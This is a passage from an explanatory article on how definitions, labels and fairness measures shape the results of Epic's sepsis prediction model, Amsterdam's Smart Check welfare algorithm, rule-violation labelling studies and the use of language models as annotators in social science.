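| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance when its predictions mattered most. In separate tests for each type of order, it scored 0.53 when only predictions from before the blood culture were counted, and 0.61 when only those from before fluids were. It makes sense that the culture made the bigger difference, because doctors often order one when they strongly suspect sepsis.

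A model also has less data early in a stay, so Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its area under the curve also fell, from 0.60 before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 before treatment, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. Much of the decline in Epic's model may therefore reflect how hard early prediction is, and the rest is consistent with a model that relies on what doctors have already done.

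Other tests of the first version raised similar doubts about timing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* that another research team had concluded the model seemed to predict sepsis long after clinicians had acted. Epic replied that this team had used a threshold several points higher than most of its customers did, which would delay alerts.

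### One new model, three results

Epic released a second version in 2022 and switched to the Sepsis-3 definition. In *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022), a spokesperson said that sepsis lacks "a single, universally accepted definition" and that Sepsis-3 did not exist when the company developed its first model. The new version also uses a more flexible algorithm, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' records.

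Dutta and colleagues tested it at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts. They trained the model on about 250,000 earlier patient visits, using Sepsis-3 to define cases. They then ran it during 198,494 visits in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. The table shows how the same model performed on the same visits under each definition. The last two columns use a threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms.

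| Definition | Sepsis cases | Area under the curve | Alerts that were right | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

A salesperson could truthfully quote 0.94 for the model and a critic 0.85, each using a different definition of sepsis. Which definition makes the model look best also depends on the measure. The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but its alerts were most often right under Sepsis-3, partly because that definition counts more patients as cases.

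The choice of patients also affects the result. About 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Hardly any of them had sepsis, so many were probably easy to rank below the sicker patients. Hospitals would most want a reliable ranking for the patients they admit from the emergency department, and among these patients the area under the curve was 0.84 for SEP-1, 0.75 for Sepsis-3 and 0.69 for the Adult Sepsis Event.

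The second version seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, and still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. The second version also outperformed the first at every site.

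Dutta and colleagues likewise found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they excluded scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they already timed Sepsis-3 onset from the culture or antibiotic. When they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the figure fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

Epic changed the definition, the algorithm and the local training together, so these studies can't show how much of the improvement came from the better definition. Some of the old problems remain. If the model had been set to catch 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged at the hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study would not have had sepsis. At Michigan, the researchers had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases because the patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available, and the model is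 unreliable without one.

Sepsis-3 also misses some cases, much as billing codes do. It requires cultures and antibiotics, so it doesn't count patients with sepsis who are never treated for an infection, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge. If the alarm correctly flagged such a patient and everyone ignored it, the test would count the alert as a false alarm.

### Whether patients did better

A sepsis alarm with a mediocre score might still save lives if it prompts staff to act on a suspicion sooner. When Kamran and colleagues' results came out, an Epic spokesperson cited research in which the model reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44% and got antibiotics to patients about 40 minutes sooner (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review).

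The 44% figure matches the South Carolina study. Cull and colleagues first ran the model in the background, then switched on alerts for scores of five or more. Among patients who reached that score and had not yet received suitable antibiotics, the death rate fell from 24.3% to 15.9%. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated 44% lower odds of death from sepsis.

The study had no control group while the alerts were on, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed to the result. Dutta and colleagues raise another problem about who counts as a case. A campaign against sepsis makes staff more alert to it, so they may diagnose milder cases they would previously have missed. This would lower the death rate among recorded cases even if no lives were saved. Cull and colleagues describe their study as "hypothesis generating" and call for more rigorous work.

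Evidence on sepsis alarms in general is more encouraging. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies of mortality and found a 19% lower risk of death with alert systems. The review covered many kinds of alarm, so it is weak evidence about Epic's in particular, and neither of the 2026 studies measured whether Epic's second version saves lives. As of August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations were using that version and more than 100 still used the original.

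## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare check

In 2019, Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning model to select benefit applications for closer review. The developers took unusual care over fairness. They chose a type of model that people could interpret, excluded nationality and gender from its inputs, asked welfare recipients for advice, and tested for bias before the system affected anyone. When the city tried Smart Check on live applications in 2023, the model still wrongly flagged some groups more often than others and was no better than staff at finding problem cases.

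### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can send it to the city's investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting and sometimes visit their home unannounced. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, citing figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of them by having Smart Check take over the caseworker's first check. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

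Officials also knew how badly such systems had gone wrong elsewhere in the Netherlands. A national effort to detect childcare benefit fraud had led to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated gender, neighbourhood and parenthood as risk factors.

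Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so staff can see what raised an applicant's score. It had 15 inputs, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in its Algorithm Register, one employee there would check whether the case deserved investigation and another would investigate it. Someone from a different department would make the final decision.

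The city carried out impact assessments on privacy and human rights, and both the consultancy Deloitte and Amsterdam's Personal Data Commission approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 people including welfare recipients and their advocates, first saw the plans in autumn 2021 and objected to them. In response, the developers cut the number of inputs and dropped age. The council still wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

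*Project overview*, on the city research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, presents these changes as a sign of meaningful participation. But the city went ahead even though the council had asked it to stop.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to support the project. But such distrust is common among people who depend on benefits. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, in which benefit recipients were more sceptical of AI decisions than other people. People who didn't receive benefits also overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

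### What "investigation-worthy" meant

The target variable was whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations by its own staff and admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

The target also combined investigation outcomes as different as a rejection, a smaller payment and a request to correct the paperwork. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) warns that a model intended to detect fraud may instead predict honest mistakes. People whose first language is not Dutch might make more of these mistakes, and the model would then flag them more often without finding more fraud.

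Staff prejudice could also get into the labels. Weerts cites an audit of DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, whose staff had picked students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as students of Dutch or European origin. If Amsterdam's caseworkers had been too quick to find fault with some group's applications, the model would have learned to do the same. As with the school's referral list, testing the model against the same labels would not have revealed this.

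The training cases were also unlike ordinary ones. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the city's welfare population. One would expect this of data that covered only people already selected for investigation. Weerts says the usual remedy is to collect new data from a random sample. Some of the 14 Dutch data professionals interviewed for the study found this hard to justify within their organisations, for example because inspectors saw little point in checking people who had almost certainly done nothing wrong.

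### Four ways to compare the groups

The sepsis alarm's results depended on who counted as ill. Smart Check's depended on what counted as fair.

Journalists at Lighthouse Reports asked the city how often the model had been right and wrong about different groups. Privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* includes some of these totals. The table shows the results for the first version of the model, scaled to 1,000 applicants in each group and rounded. "Worth investigating" refers to the judgment of the city's staff.

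| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worth investigating | 209 | 353 |
| Flagged, not worth investigating | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, worth investigating | 261 | 244 |
| Not flagged, not worth investigating | 393 | 226 |

These numbers allow several comparisons between the groups. Lighthouse Reports calculated four of them.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
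|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

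Whether the model appears biased against Dutch or non-Dutch applicants depends on how its errors are measured. It was wrong about 137 of the 346 Dutch people it flagged (40%), compared with 33% of the non-Dutch people it flagged, so a Dutch applicant under investigation could complain of bias against Dutch people. But the model also flagged 177 of the 403 non-Dutch people who were not worth investigating (44%), compared with 26% for the Dutch, so a non-Dutch applicant with a faultless application could make the opposite complaint. Both would be right, because the first measure divides the model's errors by the number of people it flagged, while the second divides them by the number it should have left alone.

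The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is relatively easy to check, since it requires only the size of each group and the results for the people flagged. The city could not calculate the false positive rate without also knowing how many unflagged applicants had nothing wrong with their applications, and staff do not normally investigate unflagged applicants.

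However, the model could have met the city's definition of fairness and still flagged a larger share of non-Dutch than Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating. If the developers had reduced the non-Dutch figure to 137 per 1,000, the same as the Dutch one, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants not worth investigating, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones. The percentages differ because only 403 non-Dutch applicants per 1,000 were not worth investigating, compared with 530 Dutch applicants per 1,000.

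All four measures rely on the staff's judgements, and a fairly small number of mistakes could change the results. Suppose staff were wrong about one in ten of the 353 non-Dutch people whom the model seemed to have flagged correctly, and made no such mistakes about Dutch people. The false discovery rate would then be about 40% for both groups, which would remove the Dutch applicant's grounds for complaint.

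### Why no model can satisfy every measure

Staff judged about 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch cases worth investigating. Statisticians call this share the base rate. For any group,

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

If two groups have different base rates, a model with the same false positive rate for both must have different false positive shares, unless it never wrongly flags anyone.

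A similar conflict affects the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who are wrongly flagged. If a model found half of the cases worth investigating in each group, and was wrong about a third of the people it flagged in each group, its false positive rates would still differ widely. Among 1,000 Dutch applicants, it would correctly flag 235 people and wrongly flag about 118, which is 22% of the 530 who were not worth investigating. Among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it would correctly flag about 299 and wrongly flag 149, which is 37% of the 403 who were not worth investigating.

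So when base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot in general equalise all the measures at once. Lighthouse Reports overstates this when it says that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. Suppose a better model found another 50 real cases among the 1,000 Dutch applicants and wrongly flagged 27 fewer non-Dutch ones. The gap in false positive rates would shrink from 18 percentage points to 11, and the gap in false discovery rates from 6 points to 5. The gaps in the other two measures would also shrink. None of the gaps would disappear, but a city can improve its model without making it less fair by another standard.

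The arithmetic also does not show that non-Dutch applicants really had more wrong with their applications. The base rates come from the same labels, so they may partly reflect which cases staff chose to investigate and how staff judged them.

### Changing the weight of past cases

The city tested the first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

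The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do. They were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Suppose the data contained 100 people with Western nationalities, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, 60 of them labelled investigation-worthy. Counting each of the 40 as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as about 0.83 gives 50 in both groups. The developers would adjust the remaining cases in the opposite direction, which also gives 50 in both groups. The weighted data then contain no overall link between nationality and the label, so the model is less likely to learn one.

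On the test data, the reweighted model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western nationals. The city's internal tests also found it 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that warranted a closer look. De Koning, who joined the team at this point, thought the results justified continuing.

But the gap between the false discovery rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. The first model had been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting made this worse. The city had not checked for this because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postal codes.

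Weerts's more basic objection is that methods of this kind work the same way whatever caused the gap. A model may flag one group more because it has too little data about them, because the labels are biased, or because poverty and poor information lead to more errors in their applications. Better data would help with the first problem and new labels with the second, while clearer forms and advice might help with the third. Reweighting does none of this and leaves every label unchanged, so if some of the non-Western applicants' labels were wrong, the method gave less weight to the correct ones as well. None of the 14 professionals Weerts interviewed reported using such techniques.

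### The 2023 pilot

Sources disagree about when the pilot ran. The Algorithm Register dates it from April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. The Pulitzer Center's article mentions only that officials had set a March start date. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications.

The city had hoped to investigate fewer people, but the model flagged more, and the applications it flagged were about as likely to deserve investigation as those flagged by caseworkers. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

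The increase in investigations is the easier result to explain. Suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating, and the model's scores were accurate for cases like those. Of every 100 training cases that scored 0.56, 56 would be worth investigating and 44 would not. If only 7% of real applications were worth investigating, such cases would be 0.14 times as common as in the training data, and the others 1.86 times as common. The 56 would shrink to about 8 and the 44 would grow to about 82, so a score of 0.56 would mean roughly a 9% chance that the application was worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports likewise concluded that the cutoff was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

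Nobody has explained the reversed bias. Chance may have played a part, because splitting 1,600 applications into groups leaves few in each. The people who applied in 2023 may also have differed from those in the training data in ways that made the reweighting overcorrect. Or staff may have judged flagged applications differently once their checks had real consequences, which would have changed the measured bias even if the model had flagged the same people. It is impossible to tell from the published totals which of these happened. When the city reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not fully reproduce its earlier results.

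It is also unclear how well the pilot allowed the model to be compared with the caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the old process. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any comparison must have used the caseworkers' results from an earlier period.

De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say the system was not discriminating. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot. Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the pilot had "positive results" on the chosen measures and ended because of the council's concerns. That account is hard to reconcile with the figures the city gave Lighthouse Reports. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, a separate overview by Lighthouse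 Reports, dates the final end of the project to autumn 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

### Whether more work would have saved it

De Koning and some of his colleagues did not think the results were a reason to abandon Smart Check, and he wanted about another year to test and improve it. The known faults give this view some support, because the city could have raised the cutoff, labelled a random sample of applications and separated fraud from honest mistakes before the pilot, but had done none of these.

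Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that cancelling it was also a choice. The city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on bias among its staff, but has postponed it several times. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

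This is a good reason to examine the caseworkers, but it does not address the objections of the recipients' representatives. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said that the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and its distrust of recipients, and a more accurate model would not have helped with any of these.

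Bodaar wanted the project to show that the city could treat people fairly. A year and a half after the pilot, he told the journalists that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, and that starting with such a complicated system may have been unwise.

Interviewed for *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the Dutch university news outlet Cursor, Weerts said she partly agreed with calls for the government to stop using algorithms for fraud detection. As an engineer, she also thought using them should be possible in some cases "if you really do it right". But a good system needs constant upkeep and many kinds of expert, and she wondered whether the money would be better spent on preventing fraud.

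### The case against predicting people's conduct

Others argue that governments should not treat this kind of decision as a prediction problem. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examined systems that make decisions about people based on machine-learning predictions about their futures. They found 47 such systems and studied eight closely, including the hospital algorithm that predicted costs.

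They identify seven flaws that they consider widespread and hard to fix by technical means. An accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision, for instance if a judge sets high bail for someone likely to reoffend and the high bail makes reoffending more likely. The outcome the system predicts may not match the goal of the decision. The training data may not match the people the system is used on. In some American courts that use one risk tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, so the tool recommends detaining too many people. Many events in people's lives are hard to predict with any method, and the errors may affect some groups more than others. People need a way to challenge decisions, but a proper appeals process takes much of the time the system was supposed to save. Finally, people may change their behaviour to get a better score.

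Wang and colleagues conclude that such a system should count as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids these flaws. In the abstract of the published version, they make a somewhat different claim, that the problems cause these systems to "fail on their own terms", meaning that the systems do not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise.

Smart Check fits parts of this argument very well. Its target was vague, its training data looked nothing like ordinary applications, and the attempt to make it fair to one group made it less fair to another. The argument that people's lives are unpredictable applies less well. De Zwart questioned whether a city could legitimately use past data to judge behaviour that it "fundamentally" cannot predict, but the model mostly estimated whether an existing application contained a problem. Investigators can check that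 now, whereas nobody can yet check whether a defendant will reoffend next year.

The hospital algorithm also partly contradicts the claim that these flaws resist technical fixes, because changing its target removed most of the measured disparity. But the researchers who changed it had a better measure of illness in the same records. Amsterdam had no independent record of which applications were at fault, only its staff's findings about the people they had investigated.

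Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) takes the strongest position, arguing that profiling people by their risk of breaking rules is inherently discriminatory and that fairness statistics offer only an "illusion of clarity". A Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism reached a similar practical conclusion in 2026. It advised the government to stop data-driven profiling and check either everyone or people chosen at random, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

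Visiting every applicant and checking applicants at random both have drawbacks. Amsterdam visited every applicant at home until it ended the practice in 2007. Random checks would subject fewer people to home visits, but if only 3% of applications are fraudulent, about 97 out of 100 checks would find no fraud. But random checks do not single out any group, and they would give the city the unbiased labels it never had. Weerts suggests comparing an algorithm with random selection to see whether it finds more violations for the same number of checks. A city that wanted to prove its model worthwhile would therefore have to carry out some random checks.

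De Zwart proposed using the technology differently, to look for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model would also need a valid target and reliable labels, and it could still overlook some groups more than others. But the people it wrongly flagged would receive an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation.

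## Labelling facts or judging violations

Amsterdam trained Smart Check on its staff's verdicts about whole applications. A developer could instead ask labellers only for facts, such as whether a bank statement is missing, and apply a fixed rule to turn those facts into a verdict. This looks more objective and is often cheaper, because someone may already have collected the factual labels for another purpose. But it works only if people asked for facts see the same things as people asked for a verdict.

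Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people were more likely to report the features that a rule prohibited than to say that the rule had been broken.

### Two questions about the same picture

The researchers wrote four sets of rules, modelled on real dress codes, school meal policies, pet policies and forum guidelines. Any one of three features was enough to break a rule.

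| Setting | Prohibited features |
|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Meals | A lot of sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Pets | A dog that is large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking |
| Online comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

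The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each setting. One group of labellers, the facts group, did not know about the rule and answered three yes-or-no questions about each item, such as whether the outfit showed a lot of skin. The researchers recorded a violation if a labeller answered yes to any of them. The rule group read the rule, said whether each item broke it, and then marked which features justified the answer.

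Twenty people from each group labelled each item. The researchers recruited 3,373 people in total through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Nobody could join both groups in the same setting.

The two methods should give the same result, because the rules depend only on the three features. People may disagree about what counts as a short skirt, but a similar share of each group should still see one.

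The facts group's answers amounted to violations more often in all four settings. For each item, the researchers compared the share of each group whose answers amounted to a violation. Regardless of which group was harsher, these shares differed by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and pets. When direction was counted, the facts group was harsher by up to 8 points for clothing and comments, and by 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. It was also more likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features.

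The averages include many easy cases, such as a man in a suit. Item by item, the groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. The figure for comments is weak evidence on its own, because each test had up to a 5% chance of a false alarm. Among contentious items, where at least 20% of the facts group's answers conflicted with the rest, the share with significantly different labels reached 63% for meals. Comments were an exception, with slightly more differences among the clear-cut ones (4.9%) than overall.

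### How small differences add up

Part of the gap may come from the rules' structure. Suppose 20 people in each group look at the same borderline outfit, and anyone who sees a prohibited feature counts the outfit as a violation. In the facts group, four people see high skin exposure, four see a graphic and four see short shorts. In the rule group, three people see each feature. The groups differ by only one person, or 5 percentage points, on each feature.

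If nobody sees more than one feature, 12 people in the facts group and 9 in the rule group find a violation. That is 60% against 45%, a gap of 15 points. If the same few people see all three features, the shares are 20% and 15%, and the gap stays at 5. If seeing one feature makes a person neither more nor less likely to see another, the shares are

1 − (1 − 0.20)³ ≈ 49% and 1 − (1 − 0.15)³ ≈ 39%,

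which is a gap of 10 points.

Careless answers add up in the same way. A person who wrongly answers yes 5% of the time will record a false violation on 5% of faultless items when there is one question, but on about 14% when there are three. So the facts group may have been harsher partly because it had more chances to say yes.

This can't easily explain why the group reported nearly every individual feature more often. But that comparison also has a weakness, because the rule group marked features to justify a verdict, and someone who had just said "no violation" had little reason to mark any.

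### Context, wording and order

Balagopalan and colleagues tested several other explanations. One was that the rule group answered differently because they knew more about the situation, since people may judge bare skin differently in an office than at a party. To test this, the researchers asked a third group the factual questions and told them the context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school, but not the rule.

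This group's answers still differed significantly from the rule group's on average, and on as many as half of the contentious items. For meals and pets, knowing the context did not significantly change the factual answers. For comments, it increased the share of items with significantly different labels from about 4% to 10%, whereas one would expect a decrease if missing context had caused the gap.

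Asking whether an item broke the rule, rather than whether it complied, also made no significant difference. The order in which people gave their verdict and assessed the features made no significant difference either, which suggests that knowing about the rule matters more than the order of the questions. The researchers ran these last two checks on only some of the items, so they could have missed small effects.

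### What the models learned

The researchers then trained models on each group's labels and tested them on new items, using the rule group's verdicts as the correct answers. Models trained on the facts group's labels were less accurate and more often found violations where the rule group had found none. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20 to 40% label noise (wrong labels) to the training data, or removing 50 to 95% of the data.

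For comments, switching to a larger model improved accuracy by 2.1%, while training the small model on the rule group's labels improved it by 5.5%. This is weak evidence for spending money on labels before models, because the researchers report that this comparison was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. Some other accuracy differences for comments were also not significant in pairwise comparisons, and which of the two text models did better depended partly on their random starting points.

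The test also treats the rule group's answers as correct. A model trained on one group's answers will naturally do worse when marked against another group's. The result therefore shows how much the choice of labels matters, but not which labels are better.

### Benefit of the doubt, or facts first

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations, because a wrong verdict could harm someone and not just misdescribe the world. Suppose a labeller is 60% sure that a skirt is short. If she is asked whether it is short, she says yes, because that is more likely than not. But if she wants to be 75% sure before accusing anyone, she will say that the same skirt does not break a rule against short skirts.

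This explanation is plausible, but in MIT News's *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations*, Balagopalan says that the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens". The rules were invented and nobody stood to be punished under them, so any leniency would have to come from habit.

There is also a case for the facts group. If a policy bans meals with a lot of fried food, a meal with a lot of fried food breaks it, and labellers who say otherwise have failed to apply the rule. Starting with facts also makes a verdict easier to check and challenge. Another reason is that, according to psychological research cited in the paper, people leaning towards a verdict may change how they see ambiguous evidence to match it.

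The researchers reply that those studies involved complicated cases in which evidence built up over time, whereas their own labellers answered everything on one screen. They also point out that many institutions decide first and explain later. US Supreme Court justices vote on a case before one of them writes the reasons, and juries don't usually report their factual findings before their verdict. The researchers don't settle which order is correct.

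The answer probably depends on what the system is for. If a school wants a model to apply the dress code as its staff would, it needs verdicts from people like its staff. Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* similarly argues that models trained on people's verdicts pick up some of their flexibility. If the school wants the code applied strictly, it should first define "short". A ban on skirts above the knee, for example, would leave both groups much less to interpret.

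The experiment has other limits. Its labellers were crowd workers in the United States and Canada, and the researchers want to repeat it with experts such as doctors and lawyers. They chose items in which at least one prohibited feature was arguably present, so the gap would probably be smaller for typical photographs or comments. It is also unclear how many real systems use factual labels to judge violations. The researchers found a few examples, including software that checks workers' clothing on construction sites, and "strongly suspect" that the practice is standard, but developers disclose little about how they collect labels.

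MIT News goes well beyond the evidence when it suggests that the effect could lead to higher bail or longer prison sentences. COMPAS, a widely debated tool for predicting reoffending, learned from records of who was arrested again, not from labellers' descriptions.

### What to do when labellers disagree

The labellers also disagreed within each group. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways of handling this. In a "descriptive" project, researchers ask labellers for their own opinions and treat disagreement as information. In a "prescriptive" project, they give labellers detailed guidelines and treat disagreement as a sign that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, to refer to factual questions. By their definition,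 both of Röttger's approaches are factual, because labellers are asked what a post is rather than whether it violates a policy.

Röttger and colleagues compared the approaches by asking three groups of 20 people to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The last column shows agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Corrected for chance |
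|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

A short definition was no better than none. People who received one seem to have fallen back on their own views. The same may have happened in the facts-and-rules experiment, where the rules did not say how large a "large" dog was. Detailed guidelines might have narrowed the gap between the two groups in that experiment.

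Röttger and colleagues think the better approach depends on the purpose. A social media company that wants to enforce its own policy needs guidelines. A researcher who wants to know how opinions differ needs each labeller's own opinion, and a majority vote would hide those of minorities. Earlier research found that labellers who were not Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. But a representative picture of opinion can take dozens or hundreds of labellers per item. One study collected ratings from 641 people and could cover only 15 examples.

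Guidelines give a lot of power to whoever writes them, and 94% agreement shows only that labellers applied the guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines were fair. At least outsiders can read and criticise them. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that labellers also record which guideline they used for each label, information that projects normally lose.

### Language models as labellers

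Social scientists increasingly use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to label texts. The researcher gives the model a prompt, usually with a codebook that defines each category, and the model returns a label. The prompt now serves as the labelling instructions, and small changes to it can have large effects on the labels.

In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) tested two models with 20 prompts that had the same meaning. Each prompt asked the models to sort 500 questions by the type of answer expected, such as a number, a person or a location. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the prompt. Results were more stable when the models rated the truth of political claims. Taking a majority vote across several prompts made the labels steadier, but each extra prompt adds to the cost. Both models were small and already dated when the study came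 out.

The prompt can also change what a study appears to find. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a model called Mistral labelled texts by their stance on abortion. The share it labelled as "against" ranged from 37.1% to 53.9% depending on the prompt. The share in the reference labels was 67.5%, higher than any prompt produced.

Some models are stricter than others, too. *UDHRBench* (2026) tested how well models judge whether chatbot responses violate human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly reported them, and ChatGPT did the reverse. Adding examples to the prompt changed how readily the models found a violation, but didn't always bring them closer to human judgements.

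### When the labels change a study's conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's labels would lead researchers to a different conclusion than human labels would. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science research with 18 models and several prompts per task, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels, either on whether there was a statistically significant difference or on the direction of that difference.

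Labels from the most capable models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and those from the smallest about 50%, barely better than the 53% for random labels. With GPT-4o, 26% of the hypotheses with no real difference appeared to have one. Where there was a real difference, the model's labels hid it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. The overall rate is the average of the error rates for hypotheses with and without a real difference, or (26 + 32 + 4) / 2 = 31%.

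These were the error rates for someone choosing a reasonable prompt in good faith. A dishonest researcher could produce false positives much more often. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Even with only the seven best models, the figure was 70%.

Whether a prompt was brief or detailed, or included examples, explained very little of the variation in errors. No style of prompt reliably prevents mistakes. This is consistent with the other results, because a small rewording can still change a borderline result.

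With 100 human labels and no model, the rate of false discoveries was around 10%, compared with 30 to 40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. However, a sample of 100 will miss many real differences, and even with 1,000 human labels the overall error rate was about 20%.

The study treats human labels as the truth and compares the models only with random baselines, so it doesn't show how often a second team of people would have disagreed with the first. Its models are also well behind those available in late 2026.

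### Whether people do any better

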